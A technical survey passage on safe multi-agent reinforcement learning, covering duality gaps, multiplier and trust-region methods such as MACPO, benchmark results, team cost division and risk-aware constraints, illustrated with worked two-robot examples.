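Always-ramp and always-corridor both satisfy the constraint, since both sides equal 0. For their even mixture, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0. The line between two allowed points therefore leaves the allowed set, so the set isn't convex and the single-agent proof no longer holds.

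### Papers that claim strong duality and papers that deny it

Researchers built many multi-agent algorithms on multipliers before anyone had settled whether strong duality holds for teams. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) point out in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the convergence of these algorithms depends on strong duality, and they prove that it fails. Their argument generalizes the equation above by showing that a product policy imposes a nonconvex, quadratic type of constraint on the occupation measure.

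A year earlier, in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) had reported the opposite for teams with partial observations. They repeat the theorem in their longer paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, and stress that each agent randomises independently, without common randomness.

| Work | Who randomises | Strong duality |
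|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues, 2019 | One agent | Proved |
| Khan and Subramanian, 2023 | Each agent separately | Claimed |
| Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024 | Each agent separately | Disproved |

The first and last rows can both be right because they concern different policy classes. The second and third both concern agents that randomise separately, so policy class can't reconcile them. The two-robot game shows which is wrong. It has finitely many actions, bounded costs and a policy strictly within the budget, and adding a final state where nothing more happens makes it an infinite-horizon game of the kind the 2023 theorem covers. Its gap is 0.83, so the theorem is false as stated.

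The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the order of minimising and maximising, which is allowed if the Lagrangian is convex in the policies. The error is in treating the Lagrangian as convex over joint mixtures in which each agent draws its policy separately. The average of two such mixtures generally cannot be produced by separate draws. For example, averaging always-ramp with always-corridor gives the shared coin toss, which the robots cannot reproduce by drawing separately.

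Khan and Subramanian later reversed their earlier position. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), they write that independent randomisation generally gives a nonconvex set of occupation measures, so strong duality may fail. They enlarge the set of policies to joint mixtures, in which one random draw selects the policies of all the agents, and prove that the resulting set is convex. With that correction, the literature is consistent, because the proofs of strong duality hold for a single agent or a team that randomises jointly, while the counterexamples concern agents that randomise independently.

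### Convergence to equilibria

When the agents have different rewards, the target is a constrained Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains from a permitted change to its own policy. This condition can be weak even when the reward is shared, as in the two-robot example. Always taking the corridor is an equilibrium, because a robot that goes up the ramp alone earns nothing. Every pair of probabilities with xy = 0.5 is also an equilibrium, because a robot could gain only by taking the ramp more often, which would exceed the budget. The returns of these equilibria range from 2 to 2.17.

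Independent learners with a common multiplier tend to reach the first kind. Both robots start on the ramp and stay there until λ exceeds 4, as in the fixed-penalty case. Then they move to the corridor, the cost drops to 0 and λ falls back to 0. Neither robot returns to the ramp, because it would still earn nothing there alone. They end within the budget, with a return of 2.

Such results are easier to prove in Markov potential games, where a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever that agent alone changes its policy. In a cooperative game, the common return is a potential. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur et al., 2023) proves that maximising the potential within the constraints yields a Nash policy. It also shows that strong duality does not always hold for this problem, so a multiplier method may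 fail to find the solution.

In their alternative, the agents take turns, each solving its own constrained problem while the others keep their policies fixed. Each problem involves only one agent, so it has no gap. If the two robots start at x = y = 0.6, robot 1 raises its probability to 0.833, which uses up the budget and leaves robot 2 no room to improve. They earn 2.13. If they start in the corridor, they stay there. This method finds an equilibrium, but which one depends on the starting point and the order of turns.

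Turn-taking requires agents to coordinate during training. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* presents a policy-gradient method that does not need this coordination. Each agent sees only the shared state and its own actions and rewards. The method reaches approximate constrained Nash equilibria under technical conditions on the constraints.

Ding, Wei and colleagues prove that a multiplier method converges for two players with directly opposed rewards, but only when episodes have a fixed length and each player has its own state that the other's actions don't affect. Over T episodes, both the regret, a measure of lost performance, and the total constraint violation grow no faster than √T. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so running a hundred times as many episodes reduces it tenfold. The condition on the states excludes most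 of the physical tasks in this field, in which one robot's movement changes what another can do.

Shared signals make the general problem easier as well. In *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) note that computing a constrained Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm is very unlikely. They instead use a primal-dual method to find correlated equilibria, which can be computed in polynomial time. In a correlated equilibrium, a common random device recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by deviating from the recommendations.

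### Multipliers without a coordinator

The methods so far assume that somebody collects the costs and announces λ to all the agents. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, remove this central point. The team must keep its average cost within a budget, but each agent sees only its own costs, along with the state and the joint action. Agent i keeps its own multiplier λ_i and its own running cost estimate G_i, and updates

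λ_i ← (weighted average of its own and its neighbours' multipliers) + η · (G_i − d)

It then clips the result to an allowed range. The agents average their critics with their neighbours' in the same way, but each keeps its own policy.

Averaging makes the local multipliers follow the shared constraint. Suppose three agents have costs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the budget is 0.6. The team's average cost is 0.5, which is within the budget. Without communication, the first agent would keep raising its multiplier and sacrifice reward unnecessarily. Kahe and Kebriaei choose the weights so that averaging leaves the team's mean multiplier unchanged. Ignoring clipping, the mean then moves by η · (0.5 − 0.6), as a central multiplier would.

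The local multipliers provably converge to a common value. If this value lies strictly inside the allowed range, the final policies satisfy the constraints. If it equals the upper limit, they are not guaranteed to, because the multiplier might have kept rising under a higher limit.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the policies converge to a unique point that varies continuously with the multipliers. Kahe and Kebriaei justify this assumption near a local optimum. It fails for the two robots under central control, whose best joint action jumps from ramp to corridor as λ passes 2. The convergence theorem doesn't apply where a small change in the multiplier can switch a team from one way of coordinating to another.

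Kahe and Kebriaei solve the multiplier problem despite the duality gap. Their bound on the resulting loss is the sum of the gap, the errors of the agents' policy networks and a term for the multipliers. The last term is at least 1 divided by the slack in Slater's condition. They scale all costs to lie between 0 and 1, so the slack is at most 1 and this term is at least 1, which is the full range of the objective. So the bound shows where losses can come from, but it doesn't show that they are small.

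The experiment uses a Cournot game, a standard model in which firms' production choices set the market price. Five agents each choose among ten production levels, and demand has ten possible states, which gives a million combinations of state and joint action. The constraint limits a weighted average of the price. The local multipliers converged to a common value and then stabilized, with constraint violations near zero. The experiment doesn't measure the duality gap, because it includes no exact solution for comparison.

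Other decentralised designs have different drawbacks. Kahe and Kebriaei describe two. In a 2021 method by Lu and colleagues, the agents share policy parameters, so they all end up with the same policy and must be interchangeable. A method by Yang and colleagues (2023) splits each agent's policy into a part for maximising reward and a correction for satisfying the constraint, but the agents have to communicate during execution as well as training.

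### Recovering the lost return

The direct remedy for the gap is a shared random signal. For teams with finitely many possible observations, Khan and Subramanian show that drawing one deterministic joint policy at random at the start achieves everything a coordinator could achieve by randomising at every step. The robots can toss one coin, or read the next bit of a random sequence they both store, and then act deterministically for the rest of the run. With a single budget, the draw needs to include only two deterministic joint policies.

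The agents have to draw their policies jointly. Khan and Subramanian also prove that if each agent draws its policy separately at the start, the team gains nothing over randomising separately at each step. If the two robots lose their common signal and each tosses its own fair coin, their return falls from 3 to 1.5. Their cost also falls, to 0.25, but only because splitting up is harmless in this game. If one of two cars must go while the other waits, losing the signal could cause the collision the constraint was meant to prevent.

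Averaging over training also produces the right mixture. If λ starts at 0, the update rule limits the average excess over the budget after T rounds to at most λ/(ηT), where λ is the latest multiplier. In the example with η = 0.6, the robots take the ramp in 53 of the first 100 rounds, with an average cost of 0.53 and an average return of 3.06. To deploy this average, the team draws one of the 100 rounds at random, and every robot uses its policy from that round. If each robot instead averages its own probabilities, it takes the ramp with probability 0.53 independently of its partner, and the return is about 1.57.

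A third approach keeps the multiplier λ after training and makes it an input to the policy. The agents learn how to act for every value of λ and, in use, keep updating it from the costs they observe. The alternation that was a problem in training is now useful. The robots take the ramp in one run and the corridor in the next, for an average return of 3 and an average cost of 0.5. The multiplier coordinates them, so they need no random signal. But the budget holds only as an average over runs, and every second run still has a cost of 1.

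The robots must also use the same λ. Suppose robot 1 fails to register one violation, so its multiplier stays at 1.8 while its partner's rises to 2.1. They split up in the next run, take the ramp together in the one after, and keep alternating indefinitely. Their average return drops to 2, the same as they would earn by always taking the corridor. Averaging multipliers between neighbours, as Kahe and Kebriaei do in training, would bring the robots' multipliers back into agreement.

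Entropy regularisation can help a team that has no shared signal, because it makes each agent's policy change gradually with λ. At temperature α = 1, the two robots have a stable resting point at λ ≈ 1.93. There, the ramp's value to each robot is 0.88 higher than the corridor's, so under the exponential policy each robot takes the ramp with probability 0.707. The multiplier method then settles on the best product policy, with a return of 2.17. At α = 0.5, the same point is unstable. The temperature must be high enough to stop the robots from reinforcing each other's choices, but in a larger game that much randomness would also affect every decision unrelated to the constraint.

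Chen, Huang and Zhou propose a decentralised primal method that drops the multiplier and works on the policies directly, which avoids the duality gap. In their numerical examples, neither this method nor the primal-dual one outperformed the other.

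## Policy updates under a shared safety limit

A multiplier increases only after violations happen, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on real machines. Constrained policy updates check each policy change against the safety limit before the agents adopt it, which requires predicting the cost of an untried policy.

### One agent: constrained policy optimisation

The prediction uses the advantage function A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. The cost advantage A_c is built from Q_c and V_c in the same way. If an agent replaces policy π by π′, its cost value changes by exactly

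E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where A_c belongs to the old policy, and the average runs over the states and actions that occur under the new one. Nobody has data on those states yet. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore average over the states that the old policy visited. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, such an estimate has the right slope at the old policy. It gets worse as the new policy moves away, so each update also limits the distance:

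maximise E[A(s, a)] over new policies π′

subject to V_c(s₀) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average D(π′‖π) ≤ δ

The policies that satisfy the last line form the trust region, and δ is its radius. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost value after such an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute size, of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a cost value above 100, so the bound rules nothing out. With γ = 0.9 the term is 1.27, against a largest possible cost value of 10.

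Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps the true cost within the budget after every step, provided the first policy is within it. It adds a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence to the estimated cost and subtracts another multiple of it from the objective. They did not use this update in practice because the multiples are so large when γ is near 1 that the policy might hardly change.

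The KL limit restricts only the size of each policy update, and the method's only information about safety comes from the cost constraint. The limit is measured from the agent's previous policy, even if that policy is unsafe, rather than from a policy judged safe. With δ = 0.01, an agent can raise the probability of a dangerous action from 0.001 to 0.008 in one update, with a divergence of 0.0097. Under the same limit, an agent that takes the dangerous action half the time needs about eleven updates to stop.

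### MACPO: agents update in turn

Agents that update simultaneously can undo one another's improvements. Suppose, ignoring cost for now, that robot 1 takes the ramp with probability 0.2 and robot 2 with probability 0.5, for an expected return of 1.2. A robot does better on the ramp if its partner takes it more than a third of the time, so robot 1 should take the ramp more often and robot 2 should take the corridor more often. If both switch completely at the same time, they split up and earn 0. If robot 1 switches first and robot 2 responds to its new policy, both take the ramp and earn 4. If robot 2 switches first and robot 1 responds, both take the corridor and earn 2.

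Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), the method of Gu and colleagues, therefore updates the agents one after another. It uses the fact that the advantage of a joint action splits exactly into a chain:

A(s, a) = A_1(s, a_1) + A_2(s, a_1, a_2) + … + A_n(s, a_1, …, a_n)

Each term is the gain from one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. In its theoretical form, the algorithm repeats these steps:

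1. Compute the reward advantages of joint actions and the cost advantages of each agent's own actions under the current joint policy.
2. Draw a random order of the agents.
3. Let the first agent maximise its term of the chain, minus a penalty for KL divergence from its old policy. It may choose only among policies that keep its own estimated costs within budget and lie within a KL radius meant to protect the other agents' budgets.
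4. Let each later agent do the same, given its predecessors' new policies. Its budgets shrink by an allowance for how far the predecessors have moved.

Gu and colleagues state that the return never falls and that the policies stay within every budget after every update. Their pseudocode permits an unsafe starting policy, but the proof requires a safe one because otherwise the KL radius can be negative.

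### A gap in the safety proof

The safety half of the theorem rests on an inequality for each agent i:

new V_c ≤ old V_c + L_i + ν · (sum of all agents' KL divergences)

Here L_i is the estimated effect of agent i's own new policy on its cost, and each divergence is the maximum over all states. The factor ν is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest absolute cost advantage of agent i's own actions.

This inequality is false in general. Suppose car 2 cuts across a junction with probability q, and if it does, car 1 must brake hard one step later, at a cost of 1 to car 1. Car 1's actions can't affect this cost, so ν is 0. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.4, car 1's cost value is 0.36, within a budget of 0.5. Car 2 now raises q to 0.6 while car 1 keeps its policy, so L_1 is 0 too. The inequality limits car 1's cost value to 0.36, but it rises to 0.54. If car 1 had a little influence, ν would be positive, but the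 inequality would still fail for small changes in q, because car 1's cost grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows only with its square.

The proof starts from a single-agent bound, which carries over to a team if it uses the cost advantage of the joint action. Gu and colleagues instead use the advantage of agent i's own action, averaged over the other agents' old policies. This is accurate for the immediate cost but omits the other agents' influence on later states. The proof can be repaired by treating costs like rewards and splitting the joint-action cost advantage across agents in the same order. Each agent then has to check every agent's cost limit, including those of agents that have already updated. The argument for the return already uses joint actions, so it doesn't have this gap.

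A corrected inequality would still permit only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, ν is about 39,600. If an agent has 1 unit of budget left, the team's total divergence can be at most about 0.000025. A single agent could use all of that by moving one probability from 0.5 to 0.504.

### The version that runs on neural networks

Practical MACPO drops ν and gives each agent a fixed radius δ for the KL divergence averaged over sampled states. It also approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic. For a change Δ in an agent's network parameters, the problem becomes

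maximise g · Δ subject to c + b · Δ ≤ 0 and ½ · Δᵀ H Δ ≤ δ

where g and b are the slopes of reward and cost, c is the amount by which the current cost exceeds the budget, and H describes how the divergence curves. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, still presents the method in this form. The solution combines g and b with a multiplier that the algorithm calculates afresh for each update, unlike the slowly changing λ of dual ascent. The algorithm then shortens the step until sampled data show a better return and a cost within budget. If it finds no acceptable step, it makes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

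According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), approximation errors in a related single-agent method can make even a recovery step break the constraint. Zheng and colleagues likewise point out that practical MACPO has no guarantee for every run because of sampling error, local approximations and a finite search over step lengths.

Costs that depend on the joint action can also cause errors. Suppose each robot takes the ramp with probability 0.67, so the cost is 0.67 · 0.67 = 0.45, and the budget is 0.5. With δ = 0.01, each may raise its probability to about 0.737. If each checks its change against its partner's old policy, it estimates a cost of 0.67 · 0.737 = 0.49, which is within budget, but after both updates the cost is 0.54. If robot 2 instead uses robot 1's new policy in its check, it stops at 0.68 and the cost is 0.5. Zheng and colleagues describe MACPO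 for shared costs with this correction. They also mention IsCPO, a 2023 method by Okawa and colleagues in which each agent passes information about its update to the next, so later agents can account for its effect on the shared cost.

### Two simpler relatives

The matrix H grows with the square of the number of network parameters, so Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which doesn't need it. The agents still update in turn, but each maximises its reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage. Clipping replaces the KL limit. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is now a small constant, moving it further in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective. With ε = 0.2, an agent has no incentive to raise a probability of 0.5 beyond 0.6.

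The multiplier restarts at 0 on every agent's turn and gets only a few gradient steps, five in the experiments, so it may still be too low when the turn ends. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly notes that the method doesn't guarantee hard constraints.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), take a different route with a method called MAFOCOPS. While the other agents' policies stay fixed, an agent's best policy within the budget and the trust region has an explicit form:

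π*(a|s) is proportional to π(a|s) · exp((A(s, a) − λ · A_c(s, a)) / α)

This is the exponential policy of entropy-regularised learning, with the agent's old policy in place of the uniform one. The agent then trains its network to minimise the KL divergence from π*. Suppose both robots take the ramp with probability 0.67 and α = 5. With λ = 0, π* raises a robot's probability to 0.75. With λ = 3, the reward and cost terms almost cancel and the probability stays at 0.67.

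Zhao and colleagues describe MAFOCOPS as enforcing hard constraints, but their implementation fixes α and uses an ordinary learned multiplier with a cap for λ, so λ can lag behind the cost here too. Like MACPO's, their worst-case bound uses the cost advantage of each agent's own action, so it has the same gap.

### Results on Safe MAMuJoCo and Safe MAIG

Gu and colleagues built Safe MAMuJoCo, a set of tasks in which different agents control different joints of a simulated robot. In 2x4 Ant, for example, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. An agent incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which the Ant is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has toppled over. In the ManyAgent Ant task, the corridor is 9 metres wide, so the Ant avoids the wall cost only in the middle 5.4 metres. Because the agents move a single body, each agent's cost depends on what all of them do.

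Their 2021 experiments used ManyAgent Ant, Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that has to avoid a moving obstacle. They divided each robot among agents in three ways and trained with five random seeds. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both reduced costs to about zero, while three methods without safety terms largely violated the constraints. No other method exceeded the returns of HAPPO, one of those three, on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally had higher returns than MACPO, but its costs fell less steadily early in training. The runs started from unsafe policies, so the theorem would not have applied to them even if its proof had been sound.

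In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared all three safe methods, again with five seeds, using 10 million samples per task. They set the budgets at half the cost that standard learners incurred after a million samples, or 25 for ManyAgent Ant, 50 for Ant and 30 for HalfCheetah. All three methods met the budgets. MAFOCOPS had the best returns overall, and MACPO's performance declined when six agents shared the ManyAgent Ant. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed different settings for different robots.

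The same study used Safe MAIG, in which agents jointly control simulated robot hands. The budgets were 15 for ShadowHandOver and 110 for ShadowHandReOrientation. MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe, and in the second task its cost dropped suddenly, along with much of its reward. MACPO's reward was steadier but ended below that of MAFOCOPS.

Zawar, Sethi and Roy (2024), in *Effect of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Safe Multi-Agent RL*, replaced the KL divergence that MACPO uses to limit policy updates with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the KL divergences of the old and new policies from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and never infinite. On three tasks with speed limits, the modified method had lower costs and similar or better rewards, but an iteration took 44 seconds instead of 12. For two similar policies, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter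 of the KL divergence. Unless the trust-region radius is reduced to match, the agents take steps about twice as large, which could account for part of the difference in results.

More recent results are less favourable to MACPO. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents WCMASAC, which combines sequential updates with an entropy bonus and limits the average of the worst costs instead of the overall average. The experiments use six Safety-Gymnasium tasks that reuse robots such as Ant and HalfCheetah but penalise excessive speed instead of closeness to obstacles. MACPO exceeded the cost limit in most of them, with 2x4 Ant as the exception, and MAPPO-Lagrangian occasionally exceeded it in three. WCMASAC stayed within the limit in all six and earned more reward than both.

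Liu and colleagues also ran a control version that constrains the expected cost instead of the worst costs. It too stayed within the limits and earned more reward than the older methods, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the underlying learner. Limiting the worst costs lowered the cost further in four of the six tasks.

### Dividing a team cost

MACPO gives each agent its own budgets. This makes each agent's responsibility clear, but one agent can't use what another leaves unused. If two agents have a budget of 0.25 each, costs of 0.4 and 0.05 exceed the first agent's budget even though they total less than 0.5. A single team budget of 0.5 would allow this combination, but it would again be unclear which agent should change its policy when the team exceeds the budget.

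*SafeDiSTL*, the method of Zheng and colleagues, keeps one budget for the team. When the worst violation rises, it divides the increase among the agents by influence, but uses the divided costs only to train the policies. To measure an agent's influence at a step, it differentiates the violation of the whole episode with respect to the agent's action at that step. The sizes of these derivatives, scaled to add up to 1, are the agents' shares. Suppose a payload's worst violation rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and three robots have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each robot's cost is its share of the 0.03 increase multiplied by three, the number of robots. The costs are therefore 0.054, 0.018 and 0.018, which average 0.03. The method updates the team budget's multiplier from the undivided team cost, and any individual limits keep their own multipliers.

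The shares reflect how strongly an action affected the violation, but not whether it made the violation better or worse, so a robot that pushes the payload away from an obstacle can receive a large share of the cost. Zheng and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also note that even when the shares add up to the total cost, they may not push the policies in the same direction as the true team cost would.

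The experiments used three tasks and six seeds. In transport, three robots push a payload past obstacles. In navigation, four agents must stay within communication range while they pass through two gaps. In traffic control, six agents regulate the flow into a central region that must not become overloaded. On the transport task with one obstacle, MACPO's teams never delivered the payload and still violated the clearance rule in 91% of episodes.

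That comparison has a weakness because the agents in MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian each had their own network, while those in *SafeDiSTL* shared one. A cleaner test compares *SafeDiSTL* with versions that also share a network and count costs the same way but penalise every agent equally. Zheng and colleagues ran these versions with two rules for updating the multiplier, one with a fixed step size and one using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. In the table, safe success means reaching the goal without any violation, and the traffic figures are percentages of those for MAPPO, which has no safety terms.

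| Measure | Equal shares, fixed step | Equal shares, Adam | *SafeDiSTL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle: safe success | 0.2% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Transport, 2 obstacles: safe success | 0.2% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Transport, 3 obstacles: safe success | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Navigation: safe success | 2.6% | 0.4% | 43.9% |
| Traffic: completed trips | 78.6% | 100.2% | 71.4% |
| Traffic: time over the limit | 0.5% | 100.0% | 0.3% |

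With equal shares, the teams became too cautious in transport and mostly ignored the constraint in navigation. In transport with one obstacle, they avoided violations in about 75% of episodes but rarely delivered the payload. In navigation, they earned about as much task reward as *SafeDiSTL* but stayed in contact for the whole episode less than 3% of the time, compared with 55% for *SafeDiSTL*.

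Dividing the cost by influence did not always make the teams safer. With three obstacles, teams with equal shares and Adam avoided violations in 71% of episodes, compared with 17% for *SafeDiSTL* teams. The *SafeDiSTL* teams delivered the payload more often and so had more safe successes, but they also hit far more obstacles. In traffic control, equal shares with a fixed step allowed more trips than *SafeDiSTL* with only slightly more overloading. Updating the multiplier with Adam instead removed nearly all of the constraint's effect, so the multiplier's update rule mattered more on this task than how the cost was divided.

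### Dividing the step size

The KL limit can also be divided among the agents. In HATRPO, the method without safety terms on which MACPO builds, every agent has the same limit. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026) instead limits the sum of the agents' divergences and gives larger shares to agents that benefit more from them. One version repeatedly picks the agent with the highest ratio of expected improvement to divergence. The other divides the total the way engineers divide transmission power among noisy channels. Both raised final performance by more than 22.5% over HATRPO, and the second's results also varied less between runs.

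The improvement bound for the first version assumes that an agent's update adds less to the return when more of the other agents have already updated. Tasks that require coordination can violate this assumption. If both robots start in the corridor, the first to switch to the ramp lowers the return by 2, and the second then raises it by 4.

Shek and colleagues consider only rewards, so their results don't show how such a division would affect safety. A corrected version of MACPO's inequality contains the sum of the agents' divergences, which stays the same when part of it is moved from one agent to another. But the predicted change in cost still depends on which agents change their policies. In the example where both robots take the ramp with probability 0.67, if robot 1 receives the whole allowance and robot 2 keeps its policy, robot 1's cost check is exact. Robot 1 then stops raising its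 probability at 0.746, where the team's cost is 0.5.

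## Which risk the cost term measures

A team can stay within its budget and still be unsafe, because the budget limits only what the cost term measures. Suppose C is a function of the state that is at most 0 when the team is safe and positive when it isn't, such as the voltage in a power network minus its upper limit. The simplest constraint requires the discounted sum of C to be at most 0. Multiplied by 1 − γ, this sum is a weighted average of C over time, where step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t.

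Consider a system with C = −1 for 90% of this discounted time and C = +5 for the other 10%. Its average is

0.9 · (−1) + 0.1 · 5 = −0.4

When the cost can be negative, a system that exceeds the safety limit by 5 for a tenth of the time can still satisfy a constraint on average cost, because its safe periods offset its violations. A cost that is never negative prevents this, but a budget on its average still permits rare, severe violations.

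Tabas and colleagues show that the multiplier method enforces an average of this kind, which matches no well-known measure of risk. Their two remedies change the cost term but not the learning algorithm.

### Limiting how often and how badly

To limit how often violations happen, the designer replaces C with an indicator that is 1 when C ≥ α and 0 otherwise, and gives it a budget δ. The average of an indicator is a probability, so the budget becomes a chance constraint:

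P(C ≥ α) ≤ δ

In the example, this probability is 0.1 for any tolerance α above −1 and up to 5, so the system does not meet a budget of δ = 0.05. The two-robot table already uses an indicator cost, which is 1 when both robots take the ramp, so the cost value is the probability that they do. But an indicator does not measure severity, so the result would be the same if C were 500 during the violations.

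To limit severity, the designer penalises the excess over α, which is C − α when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If the average excess is at most δ, then

CVaR ≤ α + δ/(1 − β)

Here β is the risk level, and CVaR is the average of C over the worst fraction 1 − β of the discounted time. The bound holds because CVaR equals α plus the average of C − α over that worst part, and replacing C − α by the excess cannot lower the result. The excess in the worst part contributes at most δ to the overall average, so its average within that part is at most δ/(1 − β).

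In the example with β = 0.9 and α = 0, the average excess is 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, so the bound is 0.5/0.1 = 5. This equals the CVaR, because C is 5 across the worst tenth of its distribution. Tabas and colleagues assume that C has a continuous distribution, but the bound also holds for this two-valued distribution if CVaR is defined as the average over exactly the worst tenth.

The following three systems all pass the constraint on the average:

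| Behaviour of C | Average | Time in violation | CVaR at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for 90% of the time, +5 for 10% | −0.40 | 10% | 5 |
| −1 for 50% of the time, +0.1 for 50% | −0.45 | 50% | 0.1 |
| −1 for 99% of the time, +50 for 1% | −0.49 | 1% | 4.1 |

Only the system in the last row meets a limit of 5% on the time in violation, and only the system in the middle row meets a CVaR limit of 1. A designer who cares about both the frequency and the severity of violations needs two cost terms, each with its own limit.

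The tightness of the CVaR bound depends on α. At β = 0.95, the CVaR of the original example is still 5, but α = 0 gives a bound of 10. The bound is exact when α equals the value at risk, the smallest level that C stays at or below with probability at least β. The value at risk depends on the final policy, so it is unknown before training. A single-agent method by Chow and colleagues (2018) learns α along with the policy, but Tabas and colleagues consider this approach hard to extend to several agents. They instead train once with α = 0, measure the value at risk on test runs and use the result as α in a second training run.

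With several constraints, the designer must also decide when the indicator equals 1. Tabas and colleagues propose an indicator for the probability of violating any constraint, but they define it to be 1 only if every constraint exceeds its tolerance at the same time. If a system violates each of two constraints 10% of the time, but never both together, this indicator is always 0, although the system violates a constraint 20% of the time. The indicator should be 1 whenever at least one constraint exceeds its tolerance.

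### What the discounted guarantees cover

Both guarantees apply to discounted time, so they mainly cover the near term. The first 1/(1 − γ) steps carry about 63% of the weight. With γ = 0.99, the steps from 300 onwards carry 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, of the weight. A system that is safe for 300 steps and unsafe forever after would therefore pass a 5% chance constraint.

The guarantees also apply to the share of time steps in violation, not the share of runs with a violation. A team that violates the limit in one step out of fifty may still violate it in every run. Likewise, the CVaR here averages the worst moments across all runs, so it doesn't describe the worst runs.

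Tabas and colleagues tested both cost terms in their two-agent landmark simulation, where C was the sum of the agents' position coordinates. For the chance constraint, they set α and δ to 0.1 and trained for about 40,000 episodes. The indicator reduced the probability of violation to its target faster than the ordinary cost term did. For the CVaR constraint, with β = 0.9, penalising the excess brought the upper bound to its target, and the bound was nearly exact.

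In the CVaR test, the ordinary cost term made the agents take less risk than the target allowed, and they earned less reward as a result. In the worked example, the same kind of constraint was too lenient. A limit on the average has no fixed relation to the worst outcomes, so it can be too strict or too lenient.

### Constraints on every state

For some hazards, such as collisions between drones, any time in violation is unacceptable. A state-wise constraint requires C ≤ 0 in every state the team visits. All three systems in the table violate this constraint.

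*MDPO* (2026), a paper on robot hands, points out that state-wise limits and cumulative budgets generally don't imply each other. For example, let γ = 0.99, with a budget of 10 on the discounted sum and a limit of 0.2 at every step. A single cost of 10 at the first step stays within the budget but exceeds the state-wise limit. A cost of 0.2 at every step meets that limit, but the discounted sum is 0.2/0.01 = 20, which is over the budget. A state-wise limit guarantees that the budget is met if the limit is at most 1 − γ times the budget, which is 0.1 here.

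A budget of zero can express a state-wise constraint exactly. If the cost is 1 in a violation and 0 otherwise, the cost value of a state is 0 if and only if no violation ever follows from it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this equivalence. However, Zhang and colleagues note that at a zero budget the multiplier rises with every violation and never falls. The training gradients grow with it, which makes learning unstable. Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

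Methods from control theory replace the sum of costs with a worst case. Let the margin m(s) = −C(s) be the distance to the limit, negative in a violation. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin on the trajectory that starts there. For a fixed joint policy and deterministic dynamics,

V_m(s) = min(m(s), V_m(s′))

and for the best joint policy,

V_m(s) = min(m(s), max over joint actions of V_m(s′))

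where s′ is the next state. Good moments can't offset a bad one, and a late violation counts as much as an early one.

Suppose two robots push a load towards a ledge. The load's state is its distance from the ledge in metres and its speed in metres per step. At each step, the speed falls by 1 if both robots brake and otherwise stays the same. The load then moves at that speed. The margin is the distance, or −1 once the load has fallen. From a distance of 3 and a speed of 2, two braking robots stop the load 2 metres from the ledge, so the safety value is 2. From a distance of 2 and a speed of 3, the load reaches the ledge with speed 2 and falls at the next step even if both robots brake throughout. The safety value is therefore −1, although the load starts 2 metres from the ledge.

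### States from which a team can stay safe

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines the safe set as the states with no current violation, and a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy never causes a violation. *FAITH* (2026) defines the feasible set more broadly as the viability kernel, the states from which at least one policy can stay safe.

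Inside the feasible set, the agents can maximise return subject to the constraint. Outside it, no policy satisfies the constraint, so *FAITH* uses a different objective there. A natural one is to keep the worst violation small.

In a team, a policy's feasible set and its cost value both depend on what all the agents do. If both robots brake, a load at a distance of 3 with a speed of 2 is in the feasible set. If robot 2 stops braking, the same state is no longer in the set, so robot 1 can't determine from the state and its own policy alone whether the load is safe.

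The best joint policy is also hard to find by improving one agent at a time. If neither robot brakes at first, one robot braking alone doesn't slow the load or change that robot's safety value. Neither robot has an incentive to start braking, so the team treats failure as unavoidable whenever the load is moving.

### Def-MARL

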